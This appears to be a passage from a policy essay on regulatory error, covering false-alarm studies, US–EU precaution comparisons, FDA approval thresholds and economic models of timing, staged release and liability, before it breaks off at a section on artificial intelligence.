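
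### What famous cases leave out

Nuclear power and social media became standard examples because people think their regulation went wrong. Technologies that governments handled well attract fewer books, so notorious failures are a poor basis for estimating how often each error occurs.

Hindsight also distorts the record. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new products are dangerous, and scientists warn about 45 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 safe ones. Officials would then face 235 warnings, of which only 45, or 19 percent, were correct. A historian who started from the disasters would find that 90 percent had a warning, and might conclude that officials were careless. To measure how reliable warnings are, researchers need to start from a list of warnings or risks, including those that came to nothing.

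### Late lessons and false alarms

The best-known collection of missed warnings, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, draws mostly on known disasters. The first volume, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards and dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar warning about CFCs to 1974. CFCs are gases, once common in spray cans and refrigerators, that destroy the ozone layer. Most cases in the second volume, published in 2013, were also missed warnings, though PreventionWeb notes that five cases show the benefits of responding quickly.

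While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. To fill this gap in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner wrote *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case only if a government had imposed a measure against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence," meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization where they could, and usually rejected a case if expert bodies disagreed.

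| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
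| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms led to restrictions on a product. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. American regulators also held back the use of radiation to kill germs in food. In the other two cases, officials overprepared for a threat from nature. They began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and planted extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

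Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their count can't support this. Critics of regulation had called all 88 of their cases false alarms, and 4 of those accusations held up. That measures how often the critics were right, not how often regulations are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner also had no matching sample of missed warnings.

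If half of the 32 uncertain cases proved harmless and had led to regulation, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox also objected to the "real" category. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) replied to the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He argued that the study had called some risks real without evidence of harm, and that in some cases it had treated deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements.

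The larger problem is that Hansen and Tickner's definition counts only dangers that did not exist, when a rule can cost far more than it is worth even if the danger is real. Nuclear power could therefore hardly qualify, whatever its rules cost. Hansen and Tickner rejected it because its critics had also worried about radioactive waste and the high price of nuclear electricity. The price is a poor reason, since safety rules helped raise it.

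The total also omits products that their makers abandoned. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is among the 11 cases in which no regulation followed. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, although studies did not support this claim. In 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name, after American women had gone 30 years without an approved drug for morning sickness. This false alarm is not in the total because the drug was driven off the market by courts rather than regulators.

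Industries that never started are harder still to count, because no list of complaints can include a product that nobody thought worth developing under the existing rules. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* makes the general point that a decision that helps or harms some people also prevents other benefits and harms, perhaps to different people.

The review is still useful. The researchers judged that nearly a third of a long list of supposed health scares, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, involved real hazards. But their suggestion that regulators can quickly catch over-regulation is too optimistic, since the saccharin label stayed in force until 2000.

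### A random sample of risks

Choosing risks at random avoids the bias toward famous cases. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, pooled about 400 published lists of risks, merged duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. The sample included smog, drunk driving, caffeine and roller coasters.

For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently scored each risk +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equal or impossible to compare. They then averaged each risk's scores over the 35 years. If Europe adopted a rule in 1980 and the United States matched it in 1990, the risk would score 10/35, or about +0.29. The average therefore reflects both how early a government acted and how strict it was. The researchers also gave less weight to scores they were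 unsure of.

The average difference in caution between the United States and Europe over all 100 risks was almost exactly zero. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a summary of the book that grew out of this research, reports that the United States was more cautious about 36 risks and Europe about 31. The two were equal on 21, and the researchers could not score the other 12. One of those 12 was "social/ethical/cultural impacts of technology," the entry closest to social media.

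The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) presents political scientist David Vogel's rival view that American rules were generally stricter until about 1990 and European rules have been stricter since. The random sample shows only a modest shift of this kind, with Europe becoming relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. Vogel's evidence comes from prominent cases, which invites selection bias, but prominent risks may also matter more, and the random sample gives roller coasters the same weight as smog.

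These scores show which government was stricter, not which was right, so a risk that both over-regulated equally would score zero. The study is still good evidence against the idea that Americans are simply bold about technology and Europeans timid. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants, seven years before scientists identified the ozone hole over Antarctica. American use of the two main CFCs fell by about 45 percent between 1974 and 1985, while European use rose by 10 percent. Fabry and Garbasso also report that nuclear safety rules were about equally cautious on both sides of the Atlantic.

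### Drug approval, where researchers have measured both errors

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), shows that this success was incomplete because an exemption for research had let companies send more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had ten babies with deformities.

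In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide with a law that tightened control of human testing and required companies to prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe. Thalidomide had been unsafe, so the effectiveness requirement went beyond the failure that prompted the law. Applications grew much longer. Parke-Davis, for example, submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958 and more than 72,000 for another in 1968.

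The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure whether the law was worth it in a 1973 study. If doctors had been buying useless drugs because of exaggerated claims, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. He compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, both before and after 1962. He concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs, so the law could not have saved much. Meanwhile, fewer new drugs were reaching the market than the growth in demand would have predicted. According to Seidman, Peltzman's annual totals were:

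| Effect of the 1962 law | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300 million to −$400 million |
| Less competition and higher prices | −$50 million |
| Net effect | −$250 million to −$350 million |

The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute reports that Peltzman compared the loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

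The FDA objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important ones had held steady. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and he thought the agency's judgments of importance were subjective. At a 1973 Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman answered that his estimate did not depend on naming drugs, because it also covered drugs that nobody had developed. His reliance on sales is easier to criticize, because many patients recover without treatment and a doctor can therefore prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing.

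William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared particular drugs and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious than Britain. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one skeptical official could block them. But American caution was right about practolol, one of two heart drugs that Peltzman mentioned to the senators. It damaged some British patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

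Slow approval does the most harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) estimated that a half-year delay in approving Covid vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. Mulligan adds that patients waiting for a drug often turn to remedies that don't require testing, so slow approval can expose them to some of the dangers it is meant to prevent.

The most useful study is *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). Drug trials usually use a 2.5 percent threshold, so a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting one that works, and calculated the threshold that would minimize the expected harm. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten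 times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

An example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose companies test 200 drugs, half of which work, in trials designed to detect 80 percent of the effective ones. At the usual threshold of 2.5 percent, the FDA would on average approve 2.5 useless drugs and reject 20 effective ones. If it raised the threshold to 25 percent for the same trials, it would approve 25 useless drugs but reject only about 2 effective ones. It would then approve 22.5 more useless drugs and 18 more effective ones, which is worthwhile if rejecting an effective drug does more than 1.25 times as much harm as approving a useless one (22.5 ÷ 18). That is likely for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it and unlikely for a mild one.

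An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), put the best threshold at 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. These figures depend on the values the researchers assigned to side effects and lost years of life, and their assumptions about how many drugs work. They also don't account for the risk that companies might put weaker drugs into trials if passing became easier. Still, the gap between 1.2 and 28 percent is so wide that a single threshold is unlikely to suit every disease.

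The FDA has since become more open to Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with a trial's own results. Its draft guidance describes the earlier evidence as pre-study information, and *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports that framing.

The American regulator was probably too slow with some drugs, but it was about right on medical devices. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used the differences between American and European device rules to estimate how much testing is best. They could not distinguish American policy from the best level, but found that Europe would have gained from more testing.

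### A law for the wrong machine

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 strictly regulated digital audio tape but missed the technology that mattered. In the late 1980s, record companies feared digital audio tape because it could copy music without loss of quality, and their threats to sue delayed its sale in the United States. Congress passed a compromise that required digital recorders to allow copies of an original but block copies of those copies. Manufacturers and importers also had to pay a royalty of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank media. In return, the law barred lawsuits against people who copied music at home.

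Digital audio tape never became popular with the public, partly because of its price and the long dispute. The law's definition of a recorder left out ordinary computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early MP3 player, was not covered either, because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. Napster, which let strangers exchange music files over the internet, launched the same month.

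Congress acted early, but it wrote the rule for a particular machine, so the rule burdened that machine and did little about large-scale copying. A law based on what people did with recordings might have lasted longer, though few lawmakers in 1992 could have foreseen Napster.

### What might predict each error

Nuclear power and social media differ in almost every way that could affect how governments regulate them:

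| | Nuclear power | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| How harm occurs | Suddenly in an accident; slowly, if at all, from low doses | Mostly gradually, with sudden harm in cases such as blackmail |
| Can people identify the victims? | Evacuees, yes; cancer cases, usually not | Victims of sexual approaches, often; people with depression, rarely |
| Scale | About 100 large reactors in the United States | Billions of users |
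| Approval before launch | Required | Not required |
| Speed of adoption | About 8 to 11 years to build a typical American plant of the 1970s | From 1 million to 1 billion Facebook users in under 8 years |
| Who holds the data | Operators, but inspectors can enter and demand records | Companies, which could refuse outsiders |
| Allies | Utilities and reactor makers, but utilities could switch to coal | Advertisers, free speech groups and a huge number of users |

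With only two cases, every one of these differences looks like an explanation. The wider cases help to sort them.

Whether a product needs official approval is probably the best predictor of which error occurs. Inaction by officials keeps a product off the market if it needs approval and lets it spread if it doesn't. Uncertainty, overwork and political deadlock therefore tend to produce over-regulation in the first case and under-regulation in the second. Food irradiation and the blocked heart drugs fit this pattern. But requiring approval doesn't guarantee strict regulation, as European medical devices and Japan's nuclear plants before 2011 show.

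Sudden harm to identifiable people also makes over-regulation more likely, because it creates pressure to act at once. Germany's reactor closures fit this pattern. Aviation mostly does not, since regulators have usually responded to crashes with specific repairs. Saccharin caused a false alarm even though its suspected harm was slow and its victims could not be identified.

Fast adoption makes it easier to miss a warning, but governments can miss one even when adoption is slow. They acted far too late on asbestos, which spread over decades. Who controls the data probably matters more than how fast a technology spreads. Drug companies and social media companies both know more about their products than anyone else, but drug companies must hand over their trial results before they can sell a drug, a duty social media companies didn't have.

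The effect of a technology's allies is clearest in nuclear power, because the technology was much the same everywhere. Japan's regulator served the power companies, while American utilities had less reason to keep fighting for reactors once they needed fewer new plants. A technology's physical traits are therefore not enough to predict which error regulators will make.

CFCs contradict the pattern most directly. Their harm was gradual, their victims were anonymous, millions of people used them and no one needed approval to sell a spray can. These traits usually go with a missed warning, but the United States acted early. One reason is that CFCs had a ready substitute, a trait missing from the table. Manufacturers could replace them cheaply in most spray cans, whereas a teenager who left Instagram could not take her friends along. A ready substitute makes a technology easier to restrict whether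 or not the warning is correct. Utilities had a substitute for nuclear power too, but it was coal, which does more harm.

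## Models of when to regulate and how strictly

Economists have built models of the choice between regulating a technology early and waiting. These models can't settle what to do about a particular technology, because they require numbers that nobody has, but they can show which facts the decision depends on.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose again that a technology is either dangerous or safe. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, U the loss from leaving a dangerous technology free, and O the loss from restricting a safe one. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × U, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

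p > O / (O + U)

If O is 10 and U is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. A government that follows this rule should restrict a technology with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, even though seven in ten such restrictions will turn out to be false alarms. One false alarm is therefore poor evidence that officials judged badly.

The same formula can help the government decide how strict a rule should be if it is applied one step at a time. Suppose a mild rule would prevent 60 percent of the harm and sacrifice 20 percent of the benefits, while a strict rule would prevent all of the harm and sacrifice all of the benefits. For the mild rule, O is 2 and U is 24, so the threshold is about 8 percent. For the step from mild to strict, O is 8 and U is 16, so the threshold is 33 percent. At a 30 percent chance of danger, the government should adopt the mild rule but not the strict one, though people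 who agree on that chance may still disagree about the strict rule if they value the harms and benefits differently.

The formula leaves out other countries. If half the harm would come from foreign companies that the rule can't reach, restriction saves 20 instead of 40, and the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. The formula also takes O and U as given, although companies have reason to exaggerate O and campaigners have reason to exaggerate U.

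### Adding time

A government can also reverse its decision, so the model should divide the losses into two periods. The numbers here are illustrative. Let p be 0.3. Of the 40 lost if a dangerous technology stays unrestricted, 8 is lost in the first period and 32 in the second. Of the 10 lost if a safe one stays restricted, 2 is lost in the first period and 8 in the second. Assume that a rule imposed at once prevents all the harm, and that everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous at the end of the first period.

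If the government waits and the technology is dangerous, people suffer 8 units of harm before the government acts. By then users and companies depend on the technology, and the government cannot remove a share e of the remaining 32 units. The expected harm from waiting is 0.3 × (8 + 32e), where 0.3 is the probability that the technology is dangerous.

The government could instead adopt a provisional rule and repeal it if the technology proves safe. The danger is rule persistence, the tendency of rules to stay in force after the reason for them has gone. If s is the chance that the rule stays in force when it should be repealed, the expected cost is 0.7 × (2 + 8s).

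| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 0.3 × 40 | 12 |
| Restrict permanently | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Wait, with little entrenchment (e = 0.25) | 0.3 × 16 | 4.8 |
| Wait, with heavy entrenchment (e = 0.75) | 0.3 × 32 | 9.6 |
| Provisional rule, with an even chance of persisting (s = 0.5) | 0.7 × 6 | 4.2 |

With these losses and this chance of danger, the choice between waiting and a provisional rule depends on how entrenchment (e) compares with rule persistence (s). If s is 0.5, waiting is better only when e is below about 0.19. If the rule is certain to persist (s = 1), waiting is better whenever e is below about 0.48. If s is below about 0.18, the provisional rule is better even with no entrenchment.

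Two governments that agree a new technology has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous can reasonably choose opposite policies if only one of them can repeal its rules. Much of the public argument over new technologies, however, is about the probability of danger.

### Nuclear power and social media on the two scales

American nuclear rules are highly persistent, so 0.9 seems a reasonable value for s. ALARA has lasted for decades, and the backfit rule didn't apply to requirements already in force. Entrenchment was moderate, perhaps 0.3. Changing a finished plant is expensive, but the United States had only about 100 large reactors, and regulators could order repairs at each of them. With those values, the loss is 5.3 from waiting and 6.4 from a provisional rule.

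Social media's entrenchment is high, perhaps 0.7, because users stay where their friends are and the companies' income depends on keeping them there. Rule persistence is harder to judge. The age limit of 13 has lasted since 1998, but an industry with billions of users could probably have defeated a rule that annoyed them. If s is 0.5, waiting costs 9.1 and a provisional rule costs 4.2. Section 230 has lasted longer than the age limit, so a decision to leave an industry alone can be as hard to reverse as a restriction.

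These placements are judgments, and the two technologies differ in how likely and how large the harm is. The values also vary from rule to rule. In nuclear power, e is close to 1 for a containment building, which nobody can add after a meltdown, and close to zero for a new layer of paperwork. Waiting to require containment would therefore have been reckless. The case for waiting applies to the later, more doubtful requirements and not to basic protection.

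### Expiry dates

An expiry date is the most direct way to make a rule less persistent. The rule ends on a set day unless the regulator or legislature renews it, so officials who want to keep it have to justify it again. If an expiry date cuts s from 0.9 to 0.2, the expected cost of the provisional rule falls from 6.4 to 2.5.

The drawback of an expiry date is that a good rule can lapse too. If the technology is dangerous and lobbyists block renewal, people suffer the later harm of 32. A 10 percent chance of blocked renewal raises the expected loss by 0.3 × 0.1 × 32, or about 1. The expiry date is still well worth having at that level, but stops being worthwhile when the chance of wrongly losing the rule reaches about 40 percent. In a country where industry can usually block a vote, a compulsory review might be safer than automatic expiry.

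An expiry date also does little good if nobody collects evidence while the rule is in force. Officials deciding whether to renew it will be as uncertain as they were when they adopted it.

### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Two 1974 papers introduced the idea to environmental economics, one by the French economist Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. Economists often call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept with a similar name.

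Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam, and nobody could restore the valley afterward. The dam would bring a gain of 10 in the first period. After that, there is a 60 percent chance that the valley turns out to have little ecological value and the dam brings a further gain of 30, and a 40 percent chance that the valley turns out to be precious and the dam brings a loss of 30.

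Building now is worth 10 + (0.6 × 30) − (0.4 × 30) = 16. An official who forgets that biologists are studying the valley would compare this with building later, worth 18 − 12 = 6, and build now. But an official who remembers the biologists can wait for their findings and build only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so it is the better choice. The option value is 18 − 6 = 12.

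An irreversible action can still be better than waiting. If the dam brought 15 in the first period, building now would be worth 21, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original paper's warning that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action but does not rule it out.

Option value can also count against regulation, because money spent complying with a rule may be impossible to recover. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where a government can't get back what it spends on cutting emissions or undo the warming that happens while it waits.

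Lost innovation can also be irreversible. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, write that researchers in the 1950s explored dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts," and safety rules came to favor the same designs. Light water reactors then became dominant worldwide, although people at the time did not consider them the most promising type for either safety or efficiency. Regulation was partly responsible, but military needs had already shaped the choice of designs. Engineers cannot recover the decades of experience they might have gained with the alternatives.

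Few economists have measured how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value a forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD also points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Delay gains little if nobody pays for the research, as in the early years of social media.

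### The case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technologies that can spread through the whole economy, such as AI. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous at some unknown date, and some of the industries using it will then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities.

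Each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is therefore to let the least dangerous industries adopt the new technology first and the most dangerous ones last. In their example, the damage is between one and five times an industry's output, and half the industries can't switch back. If the technology raises growth from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

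A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when the benefits are growing quickly and will last for a very long time.

The second figure depends heavily on the 4 percent interest rate used to compare the future with the present. A permanent loss counts as much as 71 years of today's loss at 2.6 percent growth (1 ÷ 0.014) and 500 years at 3.8 percent growth (1 ÷ 0.002). The result also applies only to large damages. If the damage in an industry is smaller than its output from the new technology, faster growth makes earlier adoption better.

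Companies left alone would adopt a new technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Industries might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media company but terrible for democracy. One remedy is a tax on using the technology that differs by industry and falls with each year that passes without damage. If the damage in an industry would be four times its output and companies would bear half of it, the right tax in the slower-growth example starts at about 71 percent of output and falls to about 12 percent after 40 years without damage.

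No government knows enough to set such a tax accurately. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder version, a form of staged release in which low-risk industries may use the technology freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date. Regulators would only need to rank industries roughly by risk, though industries would lobby over the ranking. The model has only one government, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival country adopts the technology first.

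### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's danger over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people often discover harm only through use. In that case, delaying adoption also delays the discovery.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 3 in each if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 35 percent. If people learn nothing from using it, they lose an average of 0.05 per period, since 1 − (0.35 × 3) = −0.05. But if full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, people can stop using it when it is. They still lose an average of 0.05 in the first period, but they then have a 65 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second. The expected total is 0.60,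 so they should adopt the technology despite the expected loss at first. With these payoffs, that remains true until the chance of harm reaches 50 percent.

If people can't stop using the technology, full adoption is a mistake, but some adoption can still be worthwhile. If the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of people who use the technology, then with the same numbers, the best choice is to let a little under half of people use it in the first period and expand use if no harm appears.

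| How people learn | If they can stop using the technology | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Learning favors faster adoption | Learning slows an optimist and may speed up a pessimist |
| From tests or research | Learning doesn't change early adoption | Learning slows an optimist |

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn much the same distinction in 1985. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, while a biologist can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down. They thought that uncertainty about environmental harm could more often be reduced without development, as in the forest. They also asked how much development is needed to learn anything, because if one exploratory well is enough, there is no need to build the whole oil field to learn more.

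Engineers learned about some of the dangers of nuclear power through experiments and others only through accidents. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials but less well where people's reactions matter. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but still change behavior once everyone uses it.

Gans's argument is right for many digital products, but using a product reveals its harms only if somebody looks for them. Gans assumes that the government sees evidence of harm when it appears, but social media companies could keep much of that evidence to themselves.

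Staged release is meant to show how risky a product is before the whole public is exposed to it. A company starts with a limited group of users, a regulator sees the results, and the company expands if they are good. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) support a version in which the regulator first decides whether a product can go straight to the public or needs a trial, then uses the trial results to approve or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm is not enough on its own, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes.

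The stages have to be large enough to detect the harm. If a product seriously injures 1 in 10,000 users, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one injury, while a trial with 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Even a large trial can miss harms that appear only when a whole community uses the product. A company may also fix only the problems the trial measures.

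### A cap that moves

The models so far need an estimate of how likely the danger is, and experts may not agree on one. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a forecasting study in which the 75th-percentile estimates of extreme risks from AI were about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimates. The company developing a technology may know more about the danger than the regulator does but has little reason to be honest about it.

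Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a company that develops a technology step by step, learns privately about its harms and benefits, and decides after each step whether to continue. They judge each possible rule by the pattern of learning that would leave society worst off, and choose the rule whose worst case is least bad. The best rule by this standard charges the company a fixed fee for taking part, then gives it complete freedom up to a hard cap.

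To see why, suppose a company gains 10 if its technology is safe and loses only 10 if it is harmful, because it would go bankrupt before paying for more. Society also gains 10 if the technology is safe but loses 40 if it is harmful. The company wants to continue as long as the chance of harm is below 50 percent, while society wants it to stop above 20 percent. If the company learns something alarming enough to make it stop, society wants it to stop too, so the regulator can leave that decision to the company. Between 20 and 50 percent, the company is just optimistic enough to continue, although society wants it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism," and the cap protects against it.

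A tax that rises steadily with development is less reliable than a cap. If disasters are rare but severe, each month without one can make a company a little more confident, so it keeps paying the tax and developing the technology. The loss to society in the worst case can then grow without limit. A cap on development prevents this, and the regulator can raise or lower the cap as it learns more. Regulators therefore need enough expertise to form their own view of the danger.

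In *Technology Speed Limits*, a second paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), the company can learn both by scaling up and by waiting, which combines Gans's kind of learning with Acemoglu and Lensman's. The best rule is now a limit on how much the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the company learns and however much more willing it is than society to take risks.

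The regulator sets each limit at the level it would choose if it ran the company without the company's private information. A company that knows no more than the regulator will usually go up to the limit. If it goes slower, it has probably seen something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, a danger that worries the company should worry society even more. The company's caution therefore leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had run the company.

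The proof assumes that the technology is either good, in which case more of it is always better, or bad, in which case more is always worse. It also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit.

Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through. The others may depend on threats that the regulator would later prefer not to carry out, and a company that expects this will ignore those threats.

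Suppose a regulator had let Facebook double its users no more than once every 18 months. Facebook would have grown from 1 million users to 1 billion by about the end of 2019, seven years later than it did. Researchers could have used those years to study its effects. But millions of people would have had to wait for a service their friends already used, and many would have joined a competitor. A cap on one company or in one country therefore works badly unless its rivals face one too.

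The model also optimistically assumes that regulators raise the limit as soon as the evidence improves, whereas the NRC's requirements for nuclear plants mostly tightened for decades. A limit that can only fall could not be loosened when the evidence improved either. One remedy is to combine the two instruments, so that each limit expires and the next, higher one takes effect unless the regulator publishes reasons to keep the old one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

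Competition makes it harder to set such limits. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies racing to develop AI, where those that skip safety work move faster. Oversight helps when the risk is high. When the risk is low and skipping safety work saves a lot of time, oversight mainly slows useful work, which the paper calls over-regulation. The Collingridge dilemma applies here too, because a regulator has to act before it knows either the risk or the time saved.

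### When liability is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether after-the-fact liability works better than safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Suppose a chemical company has a 10 percent chance of causing $40 million of harm. A safeguard costing $1 million would halve that chance, preventing $2 million of expected harm. If the company is certain to pay for all the harm it causes, it will buy the safeguard even if no rule requires it. Now suppose the company has only $10 million, and victims can prove their case half the time. The safeguard then saves the company only 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $250,000, so it won't buy it.

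A rule requiring the safeguard would fix this, but the regulator may not know that the same safeguard costs $3 million at another plant, more than the harm it would prevent. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), concluded that liability and regulation each have a weakness and that using both is generally best. A modest safety standard can make companies that expect to escape liability take some precautions, while liability gives the others a reason to do more than the standard requires.

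Nuclear power and social media come out differently on Shavell's four questions:

| Question | Nuclear power | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Operators, but inspectors can demand records | The companies, by a wide margin |
| Could the company pay? | Not for an accident as bad as Fukushima | Yes, at Meta's size |
| Could victims prove the cause? | Evacuees could, but most cancer patients couldn't | Often for sexual approaches by strangers, rarely for depression |
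| Which system is cheaper to run? | Inspection, with about 100 large reactors | Liability for rare and serious injuries, rules for common ones |

Nuclear power therefore needs approval in advance, while liability alone would suit part of social media. For example, a company that lets adults message children they don't know is aware of the danger, can afford to pay damages and could change the setting at little expense. Courts are a poor substitute for rules on data and design when the harm is to mental health, because the causes are hard to prove.

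Liability can also discourage useful products, because a company pays for the harm it does but doesn't collect all the benefits it creates. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) concludes that the law should block liability when a product's wider benefits to others are large, and use it when they are small. It also favors lenient standards where a government requires approval. This is a reasonable argument for Section 230's protection of Wikipedia and restaurant reviews, but a much weaker one for protecting features that mainly keep teenagers watching.

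Bryan and Teodoridis say that economic theory generally favors liability over advance restrictions when a technology's future is very uncertain. They would reserve advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. This rule is sensible for most products but too narrow for a technology that could do more damage than its maker could pay for.

A regulator that approves something in advance must also decide whether it may reopen the case. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study decisions where useful information arrives only after the activity has begun and undoing it is expensive. They find that regulators should sometimes promise not to review an approval again. Such a promise can encourage investment, but it also makes any mistake permanent. The benefit to investment helps explain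 the appeal of settling a reactor's design before construction starts. The FTC made no such promise about Facebook's purchase of Instagram, but its later attempt to undo the deal still failed.

Companies can lobby against liability as easily as they lobby against rules. Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents in 1957, and in 1996 it shielded online services from most liability for what their users post. Both industries were young, and no one yet knew how large the claims might be.

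## What the two lessons imply for artificial intelligence

Politicians, campaigners and companies cite both stories when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI). Those who want rules soon say that Congress waited too long to regulate social media, while opponents expect such rules to cause the delays and rising costs that people associate with nuclear power. Much of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a few companies can afford to train.

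### The social media lesson

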